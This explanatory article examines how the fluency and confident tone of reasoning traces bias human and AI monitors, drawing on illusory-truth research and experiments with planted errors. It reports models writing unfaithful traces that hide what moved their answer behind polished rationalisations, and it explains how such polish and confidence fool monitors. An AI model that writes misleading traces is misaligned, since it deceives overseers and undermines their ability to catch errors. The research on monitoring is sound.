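# How the fluency of a reasoning trace biases human and automated monitors

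## What does it mean for a monitor to be misled by how a trace reads?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It may contain arithmetic, quotations from a document, a plan for some code, or false starts.

A monitor is a person or an AI system that reads a model's trace to decide whether to trust or flag what the model did. Some monitors are users who look over the reasoning before they rely on an answer. Others work for the developer, such as the internal system described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models. That system reads whole records of the model's work, including traces, and pages staff who can stop a job. Outside auditors read traces too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*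 (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received raw traces from several developers for a pilot risk assessment. A monitor that is itself a large language model (LLM) and grades another model's output is called an LLM judge. Organisations now use them for code review, content moderation and compliance checks, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

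Traces are worth reading because they can reveal what an answer does not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring them for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But readers want different things from a trace. A traveller who asks when a train arrives needs the right time and has little use for how the model found it, while a safety auditor may not care about the train and wants to know what led the model to its answer.

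### Four judgments about one trace

Suppose a model is asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and travels 150 km at 60 km/h. The journey takes two and a half hours, so the right answer is 17:10, but the prompt also contains a note from a colleague that gives the arrival time as 16:55. The model takes 16:55 from the note. It then writes "150/60 = 2.25 hours", which gives 16:55 when added to 14:40, and never mentions the note.

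A reader can check whether the answer is correct and whether the trace is valid, grounded and faithful. Here the answer is incorrect. A trace is valid when its steps follow from one another, and this one is not, because the division is wrong. A trace is grounded when the input, the sources or the observed facts support its claims, and this one is, because the distance, the speed and the departure time all come from the prompt. A trace is faithful when it reports what led the model to its answer. This one is not, because the note supplied the answer and the division came afterwards.

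Researchers use the word "faithful" in two ways. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that it most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is roughly groundedness and validity combined. It can also mean that a trace accurately describes the model's internal process, which is the meaning that matters to an auditor. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use this second meaning in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, and add that a trace can reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong.

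Small changes to the train example pull the four judgments apart.

| What the model did and wrote | Answer correct? | Steps valid? | Claims grounded? | Trace faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 16:55 from the note; wrote "150/60 = 2.25 hours, so 16:55" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Took 16:55 from the note; wrote "The colleague's note gives 16:55, so I will answer 16:55" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misread the speed as 75 km/h and calculated with it; wrote "150/75 = 2 hours, so 16:40" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
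| Found a note with the right time, 17:10, and copied it; wrote "150/60 = 2.5 hours, so 17:10" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The model that copies the right time is hard for a monitor to catch. Nothing it wrote is false, and a reader who checks every line with a calculator will find no errors. But the text does not match the computation that produced the answer, and rereading the text will not reveal the mismatch.

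These mismatches are common in real traces. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark, ProcessBench, in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to label more than 1,000 traces from four models for faithfulness. The experts marked 185 of the 790 traces that ended in a correct answer as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer as faithful. These counts are uncertain, though, because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts relied on signs in the text. About 58% of the cases they called unfaithful were breaks in the logic of the chain, and by the definitions above, many of those may be failures of validity.

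### Traces that leave out what moved the answer

Experiments that plant the influence give firmer evidence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used a setup close to the train example, giving 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor in one hint, and in another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence and had an LLM judge check whether the trace acknowledged it.

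There were 10,276 such cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 53.9% for the professor's opinion, the hint most similar to the colleague's note, and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. A second scoring method put the overall rate at 82.6%, so the figure depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. By either method, a monitor that assumed every trace acknowledged the hint would have been wrong in at least one in six of these cases.

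OpenAI reports a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In two test settings, a controlled change in what the model saw shifted its answers, while the trace gave an "independent-looking rationale" that made the influence hard to detect. Davies and Bearman call this post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. They list two other routes to an unfaithful trace. A model may need to write the text to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation, or it may hide reasoning in the choice and order of words. The train example involves only rationalisation, which is also where good writing seems most likely to make an unfaithful trace convincing.

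### Plausible wording and its parts

A trace is plausible when it seems convincing to a reader. Plausibility therefore depends on who is reading as well as on the text, and it guarantees none of the four properties in the table. Here is the trace of the model that copied 16:55, in a plain wording:

> 150/60 = 2.25 hours. 14:40 + 2.25 h = 16:55.

And in a polished one:

> To find the arrival time, we work out how long the journey takes and add this to the departure time. **Step 1: Duration.** Time equals distance divided by speed, so the journey takes 150/60 = 2.25 hours, or 2 hours 15 minutes. **Step 2: Arrival.** Adding 2 hours 15 minutes to 14:40 gives 16:55. **Check.** I have verified both calculations, and they agree with the figures provided. The train therefore arrives at exactly 16:55.

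The plain and polished versions of the trace contain the same false division and omit the note, so a monitor that flags only the plain version is responding to the writing.

Fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Psychologists have long studied the tendency to rate easily processed statements as truer, which they call the truth effect. But fluency may not explain the whole difference here, because the polished version differs from the plain one in at least five ways. Its prose is smoother, its tone is more confident (with words like "therefore" and "exactly"), it has a visible structure, it includes what look like checks of its own work, and it is several times as long.

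Smooth prose and a confident tone can accompany any content, so they carry little information unless the model tends to write differently when it is unsure. Structure is less clear-cut, since the heading "Duration" may help a reader find the bad division. Self-checking in a trace is useful only if the model did the check. Multiplying back (60 × 2.25 = 135 km) would have exposed the error immediately, but the polished trace contains only a claim that the model checked.

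Length is even harder to classify as a surface feature. A longer trace has more room for the evidence a monitor needs, and OpenAI found that its monitors generally did better as models wrote more. But across the 12 models in Young's experiment, length was not consistently related to faithfulness. The model with the longest median trace, at 3,818 tokens (words or pieces of words), acknowledged influential hints 56.9% of the time, while another with a median of 951 tokens did so 84.9% of the time.

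An experimenter who replaces a plain trace with a polished one has usually changed several things at once. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of claims of checking from the effect of length. They showed LLM judges restaurant recommendations with no trace, a concise trace, a detailed trace that claimed to have checked each requirement, or a still longer trace with an additional claim of verification. Wrongful rejections of good recommendations rose mainly between the concise and the detailed trace and then levelled off, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect follows claims of verification rather than length alone. That seems reasonable, but the detailed trace added both text and claims of checking, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

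Readability still matters, because a monitor cannot use a trace it cannot follow. For this reason, Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They keep that score separate from any measure of correctness or faithfulness. A reader who treats legibility as evidence of either can be misled.

### Measuring overrating

A monitor overrates a trace when it judges the trace to be more correct, valid, grounded or faithful than it is. If polish causes this, we would expect the monitor to accept more bad traces once they are polished. But that increase alone doesn't show whether the monitor has become worse at distinguishing good traces from bad ones or just more likely to accept any trace.

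Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities. It supposes that every trace gives the monitor some evidence that the trace is good, and the monitor accepts the trace when this evidence passes a threshold. Good traces give more evidence on average than bad ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

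Let G be the share of good traces that the monitor accepts, and B the share of bad traces that it accepts. B is the false acceptance rate. The false alarm rate, the share of good traces that the monitor flags as bad, is 1 − G. (Textbooks would call B the false-alarm rate when "accept" is the positive response, so the labels need watching from one paper to the next.) With these letters, the standard formulas, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), become:

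d′ = z(G) − z(B)

c = −½ × [z(G) + z(B)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.7) is about 0.52. Both formulas assume that evidence from good traces is as spread out as evidence from bad ones. A negative c means the monitor accepts traces readily.

Take a monitor that accepts 70% of good traces and 30% of bad ones, and consider two things that polish might do to it.

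| Invented case | Good traces accepted (G) | False acceptance rate (B) | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain traces | 70% | 30% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Polish lowers the threshold | 85% | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Polish helps only bad traces | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

When polish lowers the threshold, the monitor tells good traces from bad about as well as before but accepts more of both. If good and bad traces are equally common, the share of bad ones among those it accepts rises from 30% to 37%. When polish helps only bad traces, sensitivity falls by half. These two problems need different remedies. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes a similar point about models in general, that two can discriminate equally well but have very different criteria and need different interventions. A lenient monitor can adopt a stricter threshold, whereas one that has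 lost sensitivity needs better evidence or more skill.

When good and bad traces differ in polish, a change in the monitor's threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose that bad traces are polished and good ones plain, and that polish only lowers the threshold for acceptance. The monitor then accepts 70% of the good traces and 50% of the bad, the same rates as if it had lost half its sensitivity. Yet it still distinguishes good from bad as well as before among traces of equal polish. A single stricter threshold for all traces would not undo this. To tell the two effects apart, an experiment has to include good and bad traces in both polished and plain wording.

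A more elaborate trace does not always make judges more likely to accept an answer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the judges saw customer reviews that exposed every bad recommendation. When the reviews were not labeled by restaurant, the false alarm rate rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. The judges still caught practically every bad recommendation but had become more suspicious of the good ones. Accuracy alone, which fell from 80% to 70%, would have made them look less able, although d′, a measure of how well they told good recommendations from bad, rose from 2.42 to 2.68. These figures measure acceptance of an answer, since the judges assessed the recommendation and not the faithfulness of the trace.

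The distinction matters because d′ can be interpreted only once someone has defined what counts as a good trace. If the colleague's note gives the right time and the model copies it but presents a flawless calculation, the traveller is right to accept the trace, but for the auditor it would be a false acceptance. The same monitor could therefore be very good at detecting wrong answers and quite bad at detecting unfaithful traces. An answer key shows whether 17:10 is correct, but as Shen and colleagues point out, no such key exists for the internal reasoning behind a single trace. This is probably why most experiments on fluent reasoning record whether readers accept an answer, and few record whether they overrate the faithfulness of the trace.

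## Why do people take ease of reading as a sign of truth?

Psychologists began studying how ease of reading affects belief long before reasoning traces existed. Their experiments mostly use short factual statements and measure whether people accept them as true. They don't measure judgments of faithfulness, because the statements don't describe how anyone arrived at them.

### From ease to belief

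The most common explanation is the processing-fluency account. When a statement is easy to take in, the reader feels that ease and treats the feeling as a sign that the statement is true. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defines fluency as the felt ease itself, so the account is about an experience and not just reading speed.

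This ease can come from strong contrast between text and background, legible handwriting and fonts, clear audio or a familiar accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021, *Metacognitive experiences as information*). Repetition, rhyme and coherence have similar effects. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) points out that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may merit a higher rating of truth. A legible font doesn't justify a higher rating. But people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, and Reber and Unkelbach conclude that people can't separate ease that comes from past encounters from ease that comes from the look of the text. Someone who finds the polished train trace easy to read could therefore attribute that ease to its reasoning when it comes from the headings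 and smooth sentences.

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth, and tested this by changing the experience. In training, one group saw plainly true statements ("A day has 24 h.") in high contrast and plainly false ones ("Aluminum is heavier than gold.") in low contrast. Another group saw the opposite pairing. Both groups then judged whether obscure statements were true. The first group was more likely to call the easy-to-read statements true, while the second was more likely to call the hard-to-read ones true. The reversal also appeared when Unkelbach varied contrast in training but repetition in the test, so participants had learned something about ease in general, not only about contrast.

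### The founding experiments

Research on repetition starts with *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977). The researchers gave people 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. All sounded plausible, but few college students were likely to know whether they were true. Participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements appearing every time and others only once. Truth ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether they were true or false, and did not change for the rest.

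Reber and Unkelbach say that people do sometimes take remembering a statement as support for it, but that repeated statements also seem truer to people who do not recognise them. They describe a 1992 experiment in which Begg and colleagues presented half the statements in a man's voice and half in a woman's, and told participants that everything one voice said was false. In a later session, participants judged these supposedly false statements true more often than new ones. They should have done the opposite if they had remembered which voice they heard.

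If ease is what matters, easier text should seem truer even the first time someone reads it. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Their 229 undergraduates judged 32 of these statements on a white screen, some in highly visible blue or red and others in moderately visible green, yellow or light blue. They judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance.

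McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found a similar effect of wording in 2000. As Reber and Unkelbach recount, people thought an aphorism truer when it rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when it made the same claim without rhyming ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly").

The experiments on print and rhyme are more relevant to polished traces than the experiments on repetition, because a monitor usually reads a trace once, and polish changes how a claim reads without changing the claim. Most of the evidence, however, concerns repetition.

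### How large the effect is

Psychologists usually report the truth effect as a standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings (not the d′ of signal detection theory). *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of repetition. It estimated an effect of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49) within items, comparing ratings of the same statements at the first and second encounter. The estimate was 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57) between items, comparing repeated statements with new ones.

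These figures may be too high. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued 181 studies, of which 129 reported a statistical test of the overall effect. Researchers reported finding the effect in 124 of these, or 96%. Studies with ordinary sample sizes should miss even a real effect more often than that, so Henderson and colleagues suspect that some null results were never reported. But the rate was about as high among unpublished studies, which makes it harder to blame journals alone. They also found that 49% of the studies gave too little information to work out how much the ratings varied, and concluded that an accurate meta-analysis of the whole literature was impossible.

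In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Ye, Attali and colleagues attempted a meta-analysis despite missing figures, which they filled in with estimates from other studies. They used the between-items measure and covered 182 studies, 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. Their uncorrected estimate, given in a supplement, was g = 0.57 (0.51 to 0.64), where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples.

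Ye and colleagues then found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small studies were published mainly when their results were striking. Correcting for this pattern lowered the estimate to 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44). The corrected estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 when they filled in the missing figures in other ways. They caution that the correction is less accurate when results vary as much between studies as these do.

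If ratings follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.37 puts the average rating for repeated statements above about 64% of the ratings for new ones, where 50% would mean no effect. Reber and Unkelbach cite an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl in which 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of them true. The students rated as true 59% of the statements they had seen half an hour earlier. So repetition makes people only somewhat more likely to believe a claim.

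The effect was similar for true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), and the difference was not significant. In signal detection theory terms, this looks like a change in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. If polish affects readers in the same way, it will make them more likely to accept good traces as well as bad ones.

None of this proves that felt ease causes the effect. Ye and colleagues present referential theory as an alternative that could hold alongside fluency. Under this theory, repeating a statement strengthens links between concepts in memory, and people judge truth by how well those links fit together. *Illusory implications* (2025) contrasts fluency with an older proposal by Gilbert, that people by default believe any idea they entertain and have to reject it afterwards. Neither theory gives an obvious reason why neater wording should make a new claim more believable.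 The repetition results therefore only indirectly support the idea that polished wording misleads people, however many studies there are.

### Prior knowledge and attention to accuracy

Repetition makes false statements seem truer even when they contradict what people know, according to work by Fazio and colleagues cited in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021). Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which fluency, the feeling of ease, takes priority over knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this with a model in which knowledge comes first. Existing data fitted both models about equally well, but two new experiments designed to distinguish them, with 324 participants in total, favoured the knowledge-first model.

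Much of the earlier research can't settle the matter because it did not establish what participants knew. Henderson and colleagues found that only 8% of studies tested participants' knowledge. They also cite a study by Fazio in which participants correctly answered 36% of the questions that researchers had treated as unknown.

If people rely on what they know before they rely on ease of reading, ease should matter most when they lack relevant knowledge. A person who checks the train trace can divide 150 by 60, and the result may well outweigh any impression from the prose. But the same person doesn't know whether the colleague's note influenced the model. Fluency may therefore affect judgments of faithfulness more than judgments of arithmetic, although none of these experiments tested that.

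The effect also depends on what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, it was 0.47 when participants had at first only read or listened to the statements, and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. When they had judged whether the statements were true, it was 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.03 to 0.23). Judging truth may bring relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on the feeling of ease. Henderson and colleagues raise another possibility, that people try to stay consistent with ratings they have already given. The protection seems to fade after about two days.

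General warnings did much less. The effect was 0.34 when researchers warned participants beforehand that some statements might be false and 0.44 when they did not, but the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. Telling participants that particular statements were false worked better. On average, it reversed the effect (−0.18), so repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. The form of this information seemed to matter, since corrective feedback had a strong effect and simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, but only a few studies tested each.

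The result for truth judgments shows that an early judgment weakens the later influence of repetition, but not that a monitor judging a text for the first time will ignore how easily it reads. Participants in Reber and Schwarz's study were judging truth when they saw the coloured statements, and easy print still made them more likely to answer "true". Polish in a trace would likewise act while the monitor is making the judgment.

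### Weaker evidence on print

The print result has held up less well than the repetition result. Reber and Schwarz originally found only a small effect, with a d of about 0.13. Later work suggested that ease might matter more when it is unexpected. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported in 2008 that high-contrast statements seemed especially true after a run of harder-to-read statements.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this in two online studies. They varied the contrast and the length of the runs, and in one condition participants first calibrated their screen colours. Neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected judgments of truth. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the clearer print made them easier to process. The account could still hold if faster reading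 did not feel easier, but Aktepe and Heck also combined their results with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

A related idea is that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. Alter and colleagues reported that people judged reasoning problems more accurately when the problems appeared in a difficult font. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (2014) notes that other researchers, including Thompson and colleagues, have had difficulty replicating the finding. If the effect were reliable, a developer might improve human monitoring simply by making traces harder to read.

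That paper also notes that both groups measured reasoning by the proportion of correct answers, which mixes sensitivity with the criterion. A higher score might mean only that the difficult font had made readers more suspicious of every conclusion. Given the failed replications and this ambiguity, we have little reason to expect that a monitor would catch more errors in a trace that is harder to read.

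### When ease is good evidence

So far, ease has looked like a source of error. Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on it can nevertheless be justified. They adopt a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, under which a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they set the bar at better than chance. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

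P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Here P(true) is the share of true statements among those a person has encountered, and P(fluent | true) is the share of true statements that feel easy. Reber and Unkelbach assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, and the probability that a fluent statement is true equals P(true). Someone who believes fluent statements will be right more than half the time if more than half of the statements they encounter are true. Reber and Unkelbach think this is likely, since speakers usually try to say what they believe and reference works contain few errors.

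On their assumption, however, statements that feel difficult are also true with probability P(true). A person who believes the statements that feel easy does well because most statements around them are true, and would do just as well believing the difficult ones. Ease helps separate true statements from false ones only if it is more common among the true ones.

A reviewer sent Reber and Unkelbach a calculation showing that fluency can be very informative about truth but still unreliable. Suppose that one statement in 1,000 is true, and that a third of true statements but only one in 1,000 false ones are fluent. Fluency then raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, but anyone who believed every fluent statement would usually be wrong. Reber and Unkelbach reply that their analysis covers only the statements a person has encountered, where they expect truth to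 be much more common.

Suppose half of all statements are true. If 70% of true statements and 50% of false ones are fluent, a fluent statement is true with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25), or 58%, which is modestly above 50%. But if a writer can make 95% of statements fluent whether they are true or false, the probability falls back to 50%. If the writer works harder on the false statements and makes more of them fluent, a fluent statement is more likely to be false than true.

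| Invented case (half of all statements are true) | Fluent among true | Fluent among false | Chance that a fluent statement is true | Chance that a non-fluent statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease goes with truth | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Writer makes almost everything fluent | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Writer polishes false statements more | 70% | 95% | 42% | 86% |

Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons why ease and truth might go together in ordinary life. The Great Pyramid has only one true height, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also have to be consistent with one another, and coherent material is easier to process. Human writing may provide a third reason, since a student who has not understood a proof will often explain it clumsily, and a teacher can treat the clumsiness as some evidence of misunderstanding.

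These connections may be much weaker in text from a language model. Developers train models to write well on almost any subject, and a model can present an incorrect division as smoothly as a correct one, as in the polished train trace. As a model's writing becomes more uniformly fluent, its readers get closer to the situation in the second row of the table. They may still be right to trust most of what they read. If 90% of a model's traces are sound and all are equally fluent, a fluent trace is sound 90% of the time, but its fluency doesn't make it more likely to be sound. Fluency would still be a useful cue if a model hesitated or rambled when it was unsure, so researchers have to measure how informative it is for each model and each kind of task.

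Ease of reading may also not track truth very closely, even in human text. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants on whether true statements seem easier to read than false ones. True statements seemed easier only when participants knew which statements were true. Ease seems to follow what a person already believes, so it may be least informative for the claims that a reader most needs help with.

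People can change how they interpret fluency, as Unkelbach's training experiment showed, but his participants learned from statements whose truth they knew. Someone who relies on a model for travel plans may get similar feedback when a train doesn't arrive on time. A monitor who judges faithfulness rarely finds out what really led the model to its answer, so they have little chance to learn that smooth prose is a poor guide to faithfulness.

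### From single statements to long traces

The typical experiment differs from trace reading in several ways. Of the studies that Henderson and colleagues catalogued, 75% used trivia statements and 82% repeated them word for word. Most presented the statements and tested participants in the same session, and more than half used students. Researchers have since found the effect with other materials, and *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) lists rumours, opinions, moral judgments, fake news, product claims and health information. But most of these are still single claims that a person can read quickly. The effect also seems to vary with the material. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, it was 0.41 for standard statements and only 0.17 for news headlines, possibly because the format of social media posts makes readers more cautious.

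Because a trace is an argument, its reader can check whether each step follows from the one before, which is impossible with an isolated claim about a city in Chile. Trace readers might depend less on how the text feels, provided that they do this checking. Ease is also harder to interpret in a trace, because a trace can read easily when its steps really do fit together. An experimenter who varies only the colour of the letters avoids this problem, but one who rewrites a trace to make it smoother may also make its logic clearer. Experiments in which people read AI traces are therefore a better guide to monitoring than the research on trivia.

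Repetition may still matter inside a trace. If a model states its answer early, restates it after each step and repeats it in a final check, the reader sees the same claim several times. Ye and colleagues found that repeating the gist of a statement in other words had an effect of 0.63 (0.35 to 0.91), not significantly different from that of exact repetition, though the estimate comes from only 16 effect sizes. In those studies, people saw the claim in one phase and judged it in another. In a trace, the reader meets the repetitions in a single reading, often with reasons attached, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

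The effect may also depend on the mix of texts a person sees. In 361 of the 366 effect sizes, the same participants judged both repeated and new statements, so they could feel the difference between them. In the other five, each person saw only one kind. The estimate there was 0.17, with an interval (−0.28 to 0.61) too wide to show whether the effect remains. A monitor who reads traces from a single model may be in a similar position to the people who saw only one kind, since every trace is about equally polished and none stands out as unusually easy to read.

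## Do people miss errors when a trace sounds confident?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to monitoring than the experiments on single statements. They planted errors in traces, reworded those traces to sound more or less certain, and counted how many errors 800 people in the United States still caught.

### Planted errors in three tones

Each participant saw a photograph of one everyday scene with a short description, then a trace and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The scenes came from MORALISE, a collection that annotators had already labelled. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote the traces, and about half ended in a verdict that contradicted the label. Moral questions have no answer key, so a "wrong" verdict here means one that most annotators would reject.

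The researchers left some traces clean and planted one error in each of the others. To make an omission, they cut a step that the verdict depended on. To make a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it clashed with an earlier one. To make a hallucination, they added a detail that appeared in neither the photograph nor the description. Omissions and contradictions damage a trace's validity, while hallucinations damage its groundedness.

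GPT-4 then added words that express certainty or doubt. Hedged traces contained words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "without doubt". Unlike the plain and polished train traces, versions of the same trace differed almost entirely in tone, and their lengths differed by only 1.5 tokens on average.

Participants said whether the reasoning trace contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review. They were not asked whether the trace was faithful. That question would have made little sense, because the researchers had edited the traces and given half of them the opposite verdict.

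People flagged an error in 39% of traces with an omission, 69% with a contradiction, 66% with a hallucination, and 15.5% of clean traces. Omissions are probably harder to notice because there is no text to object to. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

### Does confidence hide errors or make readers slower to object?

Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error in the reasoning, but no more likely to accept the conclusion. People flagged 50.4% of the hedged traces and 40.5% of the confident ones. If the researchers assigned the tones evenly, about 270 people saw each, and the gap is a little over twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it is probably real. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone. In an earlier version of the paper, average agreement with right verdicts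 was 4.97 for confident traces and 5.16 for hedged ones, and agreement with wrong verdicts was 2.46 for confident traces and 2.42 for hedged ones.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. That would be a loss of sensitivity, and showing it requires separate flagging rates for clean and flawed traces in each tone. They describe their tone averages as covering the three kinds of flawed trace, but judging by the arithmetic, the averages appear to include the clean traces too.

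| Verdict | Flagged: confident | Flagged: neutral | Flagged: hedged | Mean of the three tones | Mean of the three flawed kinds | Mean with clean traces included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 31.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 35.3% | 45.7% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | 52.0% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 58.6% | 69.3% | 58.8% |

The flagging rates by tone come from the earlier version of the paper, and the means in the last three columns are calculated from its published figures. For both right and wrong verdicts, the rates by tone match the average over all four kinds of trace and are more than ten points below the average over flawed traces alone.

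People may therefore have flagged confident traces less often either because they were worse at telling errors from correct reasoning or because they were less willing to flag anything. The false alarm rate for each tone would distinguish these explanations, but Park and colleagues do not report it.

In the appendix to the earlier version, the largest fall in flags for any kind of error, comparing confident with neutral wording, is about 10 points. With wrong verdicts, the average over all four kinds of trace fell by 10.3 points. If no kind of error fell by more than 10, flags on clean traces must have fallen by at least about 11. That would fit a general reluctance to object better than a specific failure to notice errors. This is only weak evidence, because the inference uses a rounded figure and assumes the groups are equal in size.

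In the same figures, readers flagged hedged traces about as often as neutral ones, if anything slightly less. The difference was between confident traces and the other two kinds. Park and colleagues recommend adding hedges or markers of uncertainty to encourage readers to evaluate a trace critically, but removing words like "definitely" looks more promising than adding words like "perhaps".

Models seem to use confident words more often than hedges. The researchers examined explanations from six models then in wide use, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found markers of certainty in 23% to 36% of them and hedges in only 4% to 9%.

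### Agreement with the verdict

Flagging depended much more on whether the verdict was right than on tone. People flagged 4% of clean traces when the verdict was right and 27% when it was wrong, although the researchers had checked that the reasoning contained no planted error. Some participants apparently took their disagreement with the conclusion as evidence that the reasoning was faulty.

They also flagged more of the flawed traces when the verdict was wrong, but the sensitivity figures below, calculated from the published rates, suggest that they weren't reading more carefully.

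| Trace | Flagged, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | | |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.88 | 1.53 |

Readers who saw a wrong verdict caught more errors because they objected to more traces of every kind. They were no better at telling flawed traces from clean ones, and may have been worse. Each rate comes from about 100 people, and d′ is imprecise when a rate is as close to zero as 4%. The results for hallucinations were close to those for contradictions.

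This is a problem for monitoring, because finding errors in a trace is most useful when the answer looks fine. A wrong answer, such as a wrong arrival time, already gives readers a reason to be suspicious. People missed 69% of the omissions when the answer was right and gave them no such reason.

Park and colleagues also report that agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), while people who flagged an error tended to report less trust (−0.45). They take this as a sign that people who agree with a verdict stop scrutinising the reasoning. But the negative correlation would also appear if finding an error made people trust the system less, so we can't tell from it which came first.

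### The wording of the question

The researchers gave an LLM judge the same kinds of trace and varied its instructions. In the first version, the judge had to say only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, which was also the human participants' task. The second version defined omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, and the judge had to say which, if any, was present. The third added an instruction to check whether a premise needed for the verdict was missing.

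| Instruction to the judge | Clean traces flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found | d′ for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Definitions and a search for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 |

With definitions, the judge became more sensitive, finding more than twice as many omissions without flagging any more clean traces. The instruction to search for missing premises mostly made the judge more prone to flag traces. It found another 11% of the omissions, but flagged half of the clean traces and missed more of the other errors.

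On the general question, people were slightly better than the judge at finding omissions, with more hits and fewer false alarms. They didn't have the definitions, so it is unclear whether their 39% reflects a limit on what people can notice or just a vague question. If definitions helped people as much as they helped the judge, the gain would be far larger than any effect of tone in this experiment.

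Park and colleagues point out that their definitions described exactly the errors they had planted, while an auditor usually doesn't know in advance what kind of error to look for. Their survey of the six models does suggest that auditors should check for omissions. In explanations from the proprietary models, omissions were the most common error (36% to 42%), and they were also the error people found hardest to detect. A newer model, GPT-5.2, made at least one error of any kind in 19% to 26% of its explanations, depending on how the researchers worded the request. However, an LLM judge counted the errors, so these rates depend partly on the instructions it was given.

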